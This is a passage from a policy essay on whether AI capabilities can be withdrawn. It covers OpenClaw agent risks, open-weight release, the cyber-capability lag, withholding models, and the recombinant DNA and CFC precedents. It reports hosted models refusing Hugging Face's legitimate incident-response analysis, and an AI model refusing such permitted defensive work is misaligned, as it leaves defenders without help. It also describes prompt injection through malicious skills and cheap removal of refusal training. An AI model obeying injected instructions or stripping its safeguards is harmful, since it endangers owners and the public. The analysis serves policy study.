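OpenClaw, an open-source agent that spread in early 2026, brought these problems onto people's own computers. The owner installs it, connects it to accounts and files, and can add "skills", extensions that other people publish. Perry (2026), in *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams*, treats it as a problem of privileged access, the far-reaching access that companies normally reserve for a few administrators. An attacker could exploit that access through prompt injection, or more directly through a malicious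 skill, because the owner installs the attacker's instructions believing they are useful. An OpenClaw agent that can read incoming email, open private files and send messages without approval also breaks Meta's Rule of Two.

The concern continued well after the launch. In June, *What the OpenClaw vulnerability reveals about the future of agentic AI security* (Luz, 2026) discussed a flaw in the software. In August, *Rethinking defense in the wake of OpenClaw attacks* (Jenkins, 2026) called for "zero trust", an approach in which a system checks every request, including those from inside the network. These are opinion articles, so they are better evidence of what worried security specialists than of how many owners were harmed.

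OpenClaw's developers can fix an ordinary software flaw by releasing a new version, which each owner then has to install. Prompt injection remains a risk after any such update because it comes from the way the underlying model processes text. The developers can narrow the agent's default permissions, but owners who want a more useful assistant can widen them again.

Employers can forbid OpenClaw, and they can usually control what staff install on work laptops and which programs may connect to the company's mail server. They cannot stop someone from running OpenClaw at home, but they can keep that copy out of the company's mailboxes. LeMagIT's *Meilleures pratiques de sécurité OpenClaw pour les RSSI*, a guide for heads of information security, warns of enormous risks but suggests that adoption by employees may be inevitable, with or without approval. It therefore recommends ways to deploy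 OpenClaw more safely. The guide applies the irreversibility argument to a single company and underrates what an employer can do.

A ban is also easier to follow if it leaves staff an alternative. In October 2026 Sweden's government barred officials from using ChatGPT and Claude for government work, mainly because sensitive information could reach the companies that run them. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT and Claude blocked by Swedish government over "problematic" security concerns*, Microsoft Copilot remained available under tighter controls, and a limited number of employees kept access to the other two through a special platform. The Swedish ban concerned chatbots and data protection, but an employer that bans OpenClaw could likewise offer an approved assistant with fewer privileges.

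Nobody can recall every copy of OpenClaw, but a copy does little without a model and access to accounts. If the owner uses a hosted model, the model's provider can refuse the agent's requests, at least until the owner switches to another provider. An owner who runs an open-weight model at home doesn't depend on a model provider, but the agent still needs an email account, which the email provider can close.

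## What can be withdrawn after model weights are released

The irreversibility argument is strongest for open weights, because nobody can collect or disable all the copies, as the argument's second step claims. How much follows from that depends on how long a capability stays on companies' servers before people can download it, and on how useful the copies are later.

### Powers that end with a download

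The provider of a hosted model has five main powers over it. A download ends or weakens every one.

| Power | While the model is hosted | After a download |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The provider can look for signs of abuse in people's requests | It sees nothing of what the copy does |
| Limits | It can cap use, check identities and block requests | It can only attach licence terms |
| Updates | It can correct the model for everyone at once | It can offer a new version, which users may ignore |
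| Revocation | It can close an abuser's account | It cannot take the copy back |
| Shutdown | It can end the service for everyone | It can remove the official download, but not existing copies |

Developers also lose control over the variants people make from a released model. People can fine-tune a downloaded model (train it further on their own examples), merge it with others or build it into an agent, then upload the result, as Civitai's users did with image models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) points out that the developer's safety results are weak evidence of how these variants behave, because the developer tested only the original. A licence can forbid some uses but is hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that Meta's open-weight models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes, which the licence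 prohibited.

Developers of open-weight models accept that release is permanent. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot withdraw them afterwards. Three of the contributors work for Z.ai, the Chinese company that publishes the GLM models.

Meta lost control of a model it had not meant to publish. In February 2023 it announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and sent the weights only to researchers who applied. About a week later someone posted them on the forum 4chan as a torrent, a file that downloaders' computers pass on to one another. Within days a programmer was running the smallest model on a laptop. Meta filed takedown requests against some of the copies, but the torrent stayed available.

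Deliberate releases are no easier to undo. In April 2024 a Microsoft research team published WizardLM-2, then took it down about a day later because the team had missed a required test for toxic output. By then people had downloaded copies, which the licence let them upload again, and the model was soon back on Hugging Face. Neither episode led to a known disaster. As of mid-2025, Özcan and colleagues had seen no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, though they warn against treating this as proof of safety.

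### How long a capability stays hosted

Most of the strongest models are closed, meaning the developer does not release the weights. Open-weight models of similar ability follow some months later. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the lag averaged four months from January to late May 2026. It combines results from many benchmarks into one index. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model then available and counts back to the last day when the best closed model was not significantly better.

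This method favours open models because it counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed one is clearly ahead statistically. If the open model had to have the higher central score, the average lag would be six months. The method also measures the lag from when the frontier moves on, rather than from when a capability first appears. GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 148.2 in January 2026, and Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April, more than eight months after GPT-5, although every score is uncertain by several points. Epoch AI gives two further reasons to think the true gap is wider: open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and companies do not release all of their best closed models.

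*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured the lag for hacking alone. It found that recent open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a model from seven months earlier that was not at the frontier even then, so the 4-to-7-month range describes the best open-weight model better than the runner-up.

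AISI warns that it tested only cyber capabilities, so its figure does not show how far open models lag in other areas, such as biology. It also warns that the figure does not predict whether open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

Other tests give similar results. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found GLM-5.2 about four months behind on cyber and six months behind overall. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on cyber. The Decoder reported that a joint British and American evaluation found Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 ahead of GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models. A reasonable working estimate of the cyber lag is therefore four to seven months, and the later results suggest the longer end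 of that range.

### A suspension in month 2 and in month 8

Suppose that in month 0 a developer begins hosting a model that is much better at hacking than any before it. Another developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model between month 4 and month 7. The first developer, or a government, can suspend the hosted service early or late.

| Who or what | Suspension in month 2 | Suspension in month 8 |
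|---|---|---|
| Determined attackers | Lose the capability for 2 to 5 months, unless they have stolen the weights | Switch to weights that have been public for 1 to 4 months |
| Casual misusers | Lose it for at least 2 to 5 months | Lose it unless they bother to switch |
| Defenders | Lose it for 2 to 5 months, unless the developer keeps serving them | Can use the open-weight model |
| A better model, due for launch in month 6 | The developer can hold it back | Stays out of public hands for another 2 to 5 months, if it is suspended too |

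The last row follows from the same lag, because an open-weight equivalent of a model launched in month 6 would appear between months 10 and 13. A late suspension can therefore still withdraw the newest capability, but not one that has already spread. Each capability has its own period during which someone can withdraw it, but the irreversibility argument depends on treating AI as a single thing that has either escaped or not.

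An early suspension might gain more than the table shows, because some developers train their models on the answers of a stronger hosted model, a technique called distillation, and would lose that source. But the example assumes that only one company hosts the capability. If three rivals offered it, attackers could switch to another in month 2 as easily as to a download in month 8.

Price will not deter many people from switching to open-weight models. AISI estimates that one long run against its simulated networks cost about $85 with the closed Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Inconvenience may deter more people, as it seems to have deterred many who used Grok to undress strangers in photos.

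### Whom withholding delays

The months gained by keeping a model closed are useful only if the right people have to wait. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this mathematically, starting with two groups who want a capability that a developer is withholding. One group is sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, and the other is defenders, the many firms and volunteers who maintain software. Each group eventually finds a substitute by stealing the weights, distilling the model, buying access through an intermediary or downloading a rival's model.

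If a group finds substitutes for a model at an average rate of r per year, it waits 1/r years on average, and its chance of having one after t years is 1 − e⁻ʳᵗ. An immediate public release raises the group's chance of having the capability at time t to 1, an increase of e⁻ʳᵗ, so a group that finds substitutes more slowly gains more from the release. If the model is equally useful to adversaries and defenders, withholding it gives adversaries an advantage exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

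In Commey's main example, adversaries have a rate of 0.95 and wait 1.05 years on average, while defenders have a rate of 0.70 and wait 1.43 years. After one year of withholding:

- Adversaries have a 61% chance of holding a substitute, so a release at the start would have added 39 percentage points.
- Defenders have a 50% chance, so a release would have added 50 points.

Release helps defenders more in this case. But if the rates are 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, release adds 82 points for adversaries and 22 for defenders, and withholding works as its supporters intend. If a model is five times as useful for attack as for defence, release may also add more to attackers' expected capability than to defenders', even where attackers would have found substitutes quickly.

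Whether a developer should release a model also depends on a third group, opportunistic attackers, who would never steal weights or distil a model. They gain almost the full capability from a release and almost nothing without one. Commey adds this group, the benefits of wider access, and a one-time penalty for releasing weights that nobody can recall, then compares four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions.

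| Policy | Share of combinations in which it does best |
|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Access for selected defenders, then public release | 31.3% |
| Controlled access only | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

Controlled access does best in 38.2% of the combinations in the top quarter for opportunistic misuse and in 2.5% of those in the bottom quarter. These shares are not probabilities, because Commey chose the ranges to illustrate the mechanisms and did not estimate them from data. Widening the ranges raises controlled access's overall share to 32.3%, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%. The model is more useful for showing what a developer needs to measure than for choosing a policy.

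It also makes the strong assumptions that access is all or nothing, the rates never change, and the developer keeps to its announced plan. The most doubtful assumption is that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently. When a rival publishes weights, both groups get them on the same day, and the outcome then depends on who uses them sooner. In a variation where both groups receive the weights together, Commey finds that immediate release beats a head start for defenders only if defenders are quicker to use them.

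With web browsers, attackers may well be quicker than defenders, even when a fix already exists. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working one-click attacks, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes in its code but had not yet sent them to users. The experiment succeeded for six Firefox releases.

### What openness is worth

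Hugging Face is the best recent example of a defender who needed open weights. After the July 2026 intrusion, its staff used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. They first tried commercial hosted models, which refused because the requests contained real attack commands. They finished the work with GLM-5.2 on their own computers, which also kept sensitive evidence inside the company. Commey notes that nobody has measured how often hosted models refuse such work, and suggests that providers could offer an emergency mode to identified responders. The incident therefore supports giving access to defenders more strongly than it supports giving access to everyone.

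Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic, Papadatos, calls this overstated, noting that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

Most arguments for openness concern benefits unrelated to hacking. People can run an open-weight model without sending their data to anyone, adapt it to a language that large companies neglect, and study its internal workings for safety research. Tse and colleagues add that open weights spread the ability to develop and govern AI beyond a few rich countries and companies. Toh and Jain, who oppose open weights for frontier models, accept these benefits and would keep less capable models open.

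Some users also value the permanence that worries critics, because a company that can switch off a criminal's model can usually switch off theirs too. AISI lists as one of the benefits that a provider cannot change or retire a model people have downloaded. A clinic that has tested one version can keep using it for years. The US government wants similar protection and, according to Commey, told agencies in a national-security memorandum of June 2026 to make sure that no vendor can disable or materially change their critical systems on its own.

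### Marginal risk and the rising baseline

Developers who publish weights often defend the decision by pointing to what is already available. In 2024, Sayash Kapoor and others named this reasoning "marginal risk", meaning how much a new model adds to the risk already posed by existing models, search engines and textbooks. Marginal risk is the right way to judge a single release, because withholding a model protects nobody if an equally capable one is already on thousands of computers.

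Each released model becomes part of the baseline for judging the next. Suppose novices with existing downloads succeed at a dangerous task 10% of the time, and each new model adds two percentage points. A reviewer who tolerates an increase of three points will approve every model. After ten releases, novices succeed 30% of the time, though no reviewer approved an increase of 20 points. Falling training costs make this problem worse by allowing more developers to release models.

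OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b, which it released in August 2025, on practical knowledge that matters for biological weapons. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's closed frontier model. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026). OpenAI's researchers concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities, and OpenAI published the weights.

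The result depends on what a reviewer includes in the baseline. A hosted model should count for less than a downloadable one, because its provider can still withdraw it. If a reviewer treats the two alike, a developer can justify a permanent release by pointing to a service that might close next month. Reviewers also need to agree on the comparison, which Zhang says is often difficult. A fixed baseline, such as the models available at the start of a given year, would at least show the total increase, and an absolute limit on dangerous capability would stop that increase.

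Even then, one cautious reviewer achieves little alone. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company is free to publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release. The least careful developer therefore sets the standard for everyone, because its release lowers the marginal risk of the other company's.

### Safeguards that travel with the weights

Once a model is on someone else's computer, the only safeguards left are those in the weights. The usual one is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, and it is easy to remove. Toh and Jain cite a team that removed it from Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing, and another that needed only about a hundred examples. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI only had to ask again a few times, without altering the model. Users can also weaken refusals accidentally by fine-tuning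 a model on harmless data.

A removable safeguard still has some value because it deters opportunistic users, who gain most from a release but would not know how to remove the safeguard or would not bother. But someone who does remove it can upload the modified model, which others can then use without any skill in removing safeguards.

Filtering the training data is a more durable approach. A model never trained on certain material has no knowledge of it that refusals would need to block. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, using knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They screened the training text in several stages to remove dangerous documents, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) from scratch. The filtered models did much worse on questions about the dangerous material, and the researchers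 observed no loss of unrelated abilities.

The filtered models resisted attempts to restore the removed knowledge by fine-tuning them on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over 10,000 training steps. They were more than ten times as resistant as models with earlier safeguards added after training. This is a good result for a safeguard that attackers can tamper with directly, and far better than that of a safeguard they can remove for $200.

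Filtering has clear limits, however. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt or through a search tool, so the protection is weakest where the information is easy to find. A state laboratory could presumably train on more than 300 million tokens. The models were also small, and larger ones may infer some of what the filter removed. Filtering works better for facts than for skills. A developer can remove papers on a particular pathogen, but a model that writes good software has already learned much of what it needs for hacking. Filtering must also happen before training, so it can't protect weights that are already public.

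### Releasing in tiers, or later

If developers cannot take weights back, they can be more selective about which weights they release, to whom and when. Toh and Jain propose three tiers. Models for learning would have limited capabilities and open weights. Research models would require registration and identity checks that tighten as capability rises, and some could be downloaded under restrictions. Frontier models would stay hosted, and only approved organisations could use them. A regulator would assess each model's capability, autonomy, field of use and safety evidence, then assign it to the highest tier that any of these indicated. Özcan and colleagues likewise want openness to depend on demonstrated safety.

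The restricted downloads are the weak part of the proposal. Meta shared LLaMA this way, and a single leak made the weights public. A regulator that would be alarmed to see a model on a public website should not let the developer send copies to hundreds of approved researchers. Those researchers could do most of their work through a hosted service with deeper access. The tiers would also need to apply in several countries, because many of the leading open-weight models now come from China.

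Tse and colleagues argue that developers should set stricter limits on dangerous capability for open-weight models than for hosted ones. Some of them work for a company whose own models would be constrained by these limits.

Delaying a release is easier to arrange than tiered access, and developers already do it. OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2 in 2019, 264 days after announcing the model. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights in July 2026, eleven days after launch. Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights while it finished safety work. By mid-October, however, Epoch AI was ranking GLM-5.3 as the top open-weight model.

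A delay helps defenders only if they get the model first and finish their repairs in time. In Commey's formula, the chance that defenders finish first is m/(m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m + s)w)), where m is the yearly rate at which defenders put protection in place, s is the yearly rate at which adversaries find substitutes, and w is the length of the head start in years.

With Commey's main values, m = 2.5 and s = 0.95, a six-month head start gives defenders a 60% chance. Eleven days would give them 7%, and Moonshot opened the hosted model at once, so it did not reserve those days for defenders. Even a long head start may not help. If defenders need two years on average and adversaries need three months, a one-year head start gives defenders only an 11% chance, and an unlimited one would not raise it above one in nine. A developer that announces a delay should therefore say what it expects defenders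 to finish before the delay ends.

### What a European recall can reach

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. Under Article 93 it can request that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that does not comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have extra duties for models that pose systemic risk, and a model is presumed to pose such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴, just below the threshold, but the Commission can also classify a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds.

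For a hosted model such a request could be fully effective in Europe. For an open-weight model its reach depends on who holds the copy:

- The developer can delete its official download page, close its own hosted service and stop publishing new versions.
- Hosting sites can remove copies that other people have uploaded, but the request goes to the developer, so somebody has to find the copies and ask each site separately.
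- Companies that run the model for paying customers are visible businesses. The developer can ask them to stop, and national authorities can act against the AI systems they sell in the EU.
- People with private copies are out of reach, as are companies outside the EU with no customers there. A permissive licence such as the one DeepSeek chose for its R1 model also leaves the developer with little legal basis for demanding copies back.

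A recall would therefore remove most of the convenient ways to get a model, but it would stop few people who were determined to get one. It would work best soon after release, while few people had copies. The WizardLM-2 case suggests that even one day after release may be too late for a model in high demand.

Access to the largest models is easier to restrict than this suggests, because few people can run them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes, about 58 times the memory of a 24 GB graphics card, and Moonshot recommends a cluster of at least 64 specialised chips. Most people who want to use Kimi K3 must therefore rent it from one of many possible hosting companies, which can monitor them, close their accounts or obey a regulator.

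Smaller models weaken the protection that hardware requirements provide. OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model needs only 16 GB of memory, which an ordinary laptop can have. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year. If that still holds, regulators can rely on hardware to limit access to a frontier capability for about a year, or less if attackers are willing to buy a few expensive machines.

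Old copies also don't get fixes, and someone who has kept a recalled model may get no new versions at all. This matters more to a business, which will usually prefer a supported product, than to an attacker, who may prefer the old version because its safeguards are weak.

Most copies eventually fall out of use because better models become available. Few people now have a reason to run the leaked LLaMA models, for example. But this does not reduce danger if the replacement is a more capable downloadable model. It also depends on new releases. If every developer stopped publishing weights, the last generation would remain the best available, and people would keep using it for longer.

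How harmful an old copy remains depends mainly on the defences against it. Software companies can use newer models to find the flaws that an old one would exploit. Once they fix those flaws and users install the updates, the old model is less useful for attacks. A model that helps someone make a pathogen loses its usefulness more slowly, because a vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute than a software update.

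## Two earlier technologies that were halted: recombinant DNA and CFCs

Nobody can collect every copy of a released model, but the argument that AI can't be withdrawn often rests on the broader claim that people never give up a technology once they have it. Two very different cases test that claim. In 1974 biologists agreed to put off some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different species, and about seven months later agreed that most of the work could go ahead under safety rules. In 1987 governments agreed to cut back chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that industry had used worldwide for decades, and they have since ended almost all production for ordinary uses.

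### The call of 1974 and the Asilomar meeting

Researchers make recombinant DNA by using an enzyme to cut open a small loop of bacterial DNA, inserting DNA from another species, and returning the loop to a bacterium. The bacterium copies the foreign gene every time it divides. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was working on recombinants with genes from a tumour virus. A colleague warned him that they might get into *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg held off because he could not be certain that his staff were safe, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

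In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) then asked scientists worldwide to defer two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The 11 signatories admitted they were responding to "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to devise guidelines and called for an international meeting early the next year.

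The request was narrow. In *The moratorium letter regarding risky experiments*, Berg later objected to the word "moratorium" because the letter allowed a wide variety of experiments to continue. Berg and Singer (1995) report in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that many scientists disliked the request but everyone complied. Both had helped organise the effort, and a violation could have gone unnoticed because nobody was inspecting laboratories.

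In February 1975 about 150 people from 15 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reports that they agreed most work should proceed if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk. They agreed to defer three kinds of experiment: cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

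### The NIH guidelines

The NIH issued its guidelines in mid-1976. They banned some experiments and gave every other kind two ratings, one for the laboratory and one for the organism. Talbot describes these ratings in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*.

| Level | What it required |
|---|---|
| P1 | The ordinary practice of a hospital microbiology laboratory |
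| P2 | Safety cabinets for certain steps, such as those that might spray droplets |
| P3 | Air that flows into the whole laboratory, so that microbes do not drift out |
| P4 | Airtight cabinets that scientists reach into through gloves, with airlocks and showers |
| EK1 | A standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, which is unlikely to settle in the human gut |
| EK2 | A weakened K-12 strain, of which about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside |
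| EK3 | An EK2 strain that researchers had also tested by feeding it to animals |

The two kinds of containment backed each other up. If someone spilled ten billion EK2 bacteria, about 100 would probably survive, so the laboratory still needed physical barriers.

The NIH soon loosened its rules. In 1977 a workshop of experts concluded that *E. coli* K-12 was harmless and that inserted DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* (Fredrickson) recalls the long struggle before the NIH lowered most containment levels in December 1978. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) reports that about 80% of all studies used K-12, and that the NIH exempted research with it in July 1981. The following February, the NIH's advisory committee considered making the guidelines voluntary, but voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory for institutions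 with NIH funding. By 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated, and good high schools taught them.

This moratorium therefore ended in engineering standards. The biologists needed the delay to agree on them before the riskiest work spread, whereas people who favour best practices for AI would like to start with standards.

### Why biologists complied

The technique was two years old in 1974, and the signatories knew of only "several groups" planning to extend it. Scientists also gave up little by waiting, because a meeting was already expected when the request was made and nobody had a product to sell. Berg and Singer write that useful products took longer than expected and became common only from the mid-1980s.

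Funding mattered too, because the NIH paid for the vast majority of American projects and could withdraw its support, as the National Library of Medicine points out. The threat of losing funding probably explains compliance with the guidelines better than compliance with the earlier moratorium, which depended mainly on scientists' opinion of one another. The threat also didn't bind private companies. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, but none reached a floor vote in either chamber. Still, most companies followed the guidelines voluntarily.

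In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month stop to P3 and P4 research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It appointed a board of residents, including a nurse and the owner of a heating-oil business, none of whom knew anything about the subject. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions.

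Berg and Singer concede that the scientists who saw no danger were right, since millions of experiments had caused no documented harm to public health. The early caution was still reasonable in 1974, even if it looks excessive in hindsight, because almost nobody had data and caution meant only a short delay to part of one field. AI developers have less reason to hope that the danger is not real, because their agents have already broken into other companies' systems.

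### What the Asilomar meeting left out

The organisers kept the agenda to laboratory safety. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign site GMWatch (2025), objected that they discussed "the means, not the ends" and excluded possible abuses. Susan Wright, another historian, argues in Biosafety Now's *spineless again* that the meeting's purpose was to support an earlier decision to let the NIH write voluntary controls, so Berg and his colleagues had to exclude military, industrial and medical uses. Berg and Singer reply that they left out ethics and law deliberately, because time was short and the applications were still speculative.

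That defence is fair for gene therapy, which was years away, but weak for weapons. Many people thought the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had settled the matter, and in June 1982 the NIH committee declined to add its own ban on using recombinant DNA for biological weapons because it judged the convention broad enough. But the Soviet Union, which had joined the convention, was secretly running a large weapons programme that included genetically engineering pathogens. Airlocks and weakened bacteria protect people from accidents, but not from someone who wants to make a dangerous organism. When scientists returned to Asilomar in 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary, they put biological weapons on the agenda, according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*.

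### How the Montreal Protocol phased out CFCs

CFCs were harder to halt because people everywhere already depended on them in refrigerators, air conditioners, foam and aerosol cans. The gases drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and every country has since ratified it, according to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO).

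The first version of the treaty required rich countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Governments tightened it in 1990 and 1992, requiring rich countries to stop production by 1996, apart from a few exempt uses. Poorer countries had until 2010. Starting with a modest target made the treaty easier to sign, and regular scientific reviews gave governments a reason to strengthen it.

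The treaty also made it costly to stay out. Members may not trade CFCs with non-members, and the rules extended to imports of products that contained them, such as refrigerators. A country that refused to join could keep making CFCs, but it would lose most of its customers. Since 1991, rich countries have paid into a fund that covers poorer countries' extra costs, such as converting a refrigerator factory to another gas.

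Substitutes made the CFC phase-out easier. Chemical companies first sold HCFCs, which damage ozone less, then HFCs, which do not damage it. But HFCs are strong greenhouse gases, so governments agreed in 2016 to phase them down as well. WMO expects this to avoid up to 0.5 °C of warming by the end of the century.

Countries have now phased out 99% of ozone-depleting substances, according to WMO figures reported in Infostart's *Fény az alagút végén* (2026). If emissions had continued at the rate of the 1970s and early 1980s, the ozone layer would have almost disappeared by the middle of this century, according to Laura Revell of the University of Canterbury in Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025).

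### The unexpected CFC-11 emissions

In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and his colleagues reported that somebody was apparently making CFC-11 again. Countries had declared almost no production since 2010, so its concentration in the air should have kept falling steadily. NOAA's air samples showed that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012, which implied that emissions had risen by roughly a quarter. The gap in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened, so the source was in the north, and other evidence pointed to eastern Asia.

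The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese firms using CFC-11 to make insulating foam because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues combined measurements from South Korea and Japan with models of how winds carry gases, and traced at least 40 to 60% of the global rise to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. China stepped up its enforcement, and by 2019 emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level.

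Near-universal membership in the treaty did not prevent several years of cheating, but the cheating did not undo the phase-out. The foam makers could hide their purchases from inspectors, but their gas mixed into air that scientists in other countries were sampling.

### Ending production and waiting for the air to clear

The 99% figure describes production and use. Old refrigerators and the foam in buildings still contain CFCs and slowly leak them, and the Montreal Protocol does not require owners to hand them in. No one can recover the gas that has already escaped. A molecule of CFC-11 lasts about 50 years on average, so even if every leak stopped today, e^(−25/50), or about 61%, of the CFC-11 now in the air would still be there in 25 years.

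Recovery is therefore slow. WMO reports that ozone-depleting substances above Antarctica have declined by about a third since their peak around 2000, relative to the level before the ozone hole. The 2022 scientific assessment forecast that, if policies stayed in place, ozone would return to 1980 values by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic.

The size of the Antarctic ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to its recovery. In 2025 the hole was among the five weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). In 2026 it was the largest in a decade because the band of winds that encloses it was unusually strong. But a NASA scientist in ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) estimates that it would have been one to two million square miles larger with the chlorine levels of 2000. In the same article, NOAA and NASA researchers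 expect the hole to recover by the 2070s.

The treaty exempts ozone-depleting substances that factories use as feedstock, meaning raw material for other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5% would escape. Such industrial emissions are now delaying the ozone layer's recovery, according to *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026). *Repair delayed* (Down To Earth, 2026) reports that these emissions and space debris could together delay recovery by up to a decade.

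### Did the stem-cell limits drive research abroad?

Shahid offers no evidence for his claim that an American moratorium sent embryonic stem-cell researchers to other countries. The policy he refers to began in August 2001, when President George W. Bush limited federal funding to cell lines that already existed. Barack Obama lifted the limit in 2009.

Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern tested its effects in *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), using citations to estimate how much research Americans would otherwise have done. They found that American output fell 35 to 40% short of that estimate. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003. Output then recovered, mainly at elite universities and through collaboration with foreign scientists.

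So Shahid is right that the policy did damage, at least for a while. But a shortfall in American papers doesn't necessarily mean that scientists left the country. Some did, including Roger Pedersen, who moved from San Francisco to Cambridge in England. Others found new funding at home, particularly after Californians voted in 2004 to spend $3 billion on the field. The study also doesn't measure how many treatments patients lost.

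Scientists could get around the funding limit by changing funder or country, but there were few such ways around the other two halts. Biologists everywhere joined the 1974 deferral, and the Montreal Protocol's trade rules meant that CFC makers had little to gain by moving.

### Choosing precedents

Restraint is more common than these three cases suggest. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) lists valuable technologies that she thinks have advanced far more slowly than they could have because people worried about safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, human cloning, gene drives, geoengineering and recreational drugs. Countries barely pursue human cloning, even though they have no explicit agreement not to. Some restraint was probably a mistake. Grace notes that US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection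 killed about 500,000 people a year.

She offers the list as guesses, and the technologies on it had very different outcomes. It includes fracking and genetically modified crops, which are both big business in the United States. The list is good evidence that societies often slow technologies down, but weaker evidence that they can stop one permanently.

It also lacks a denominator, which is the total number of serious attempts to stop a technology. If people had tried to stop 100 technologies and succeeded with 30, a supporter of a halt could list the 30 successes and an opponent could list the 70 failures, but neither list alone would show the success rate. LeCun's printing press precedent has the same defect. Forgotten cases add a further bias, because when people abandon a technology early, there is no industry whose members would remember it.

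Recombinant DNA and CFCs are both famous successes, so they can refute the claim that restraint never works, but they cannot show how often it works. Accounts of famous successes also tend to become distorted. The historian Luis Campos told Michigan Public (2025) that Asilomar had become a "mythical sort of event" that people invoke in all sorts of ways.

### Which features AI shares

A comparison of what made the two halts possible is more useful than a count of precedents.

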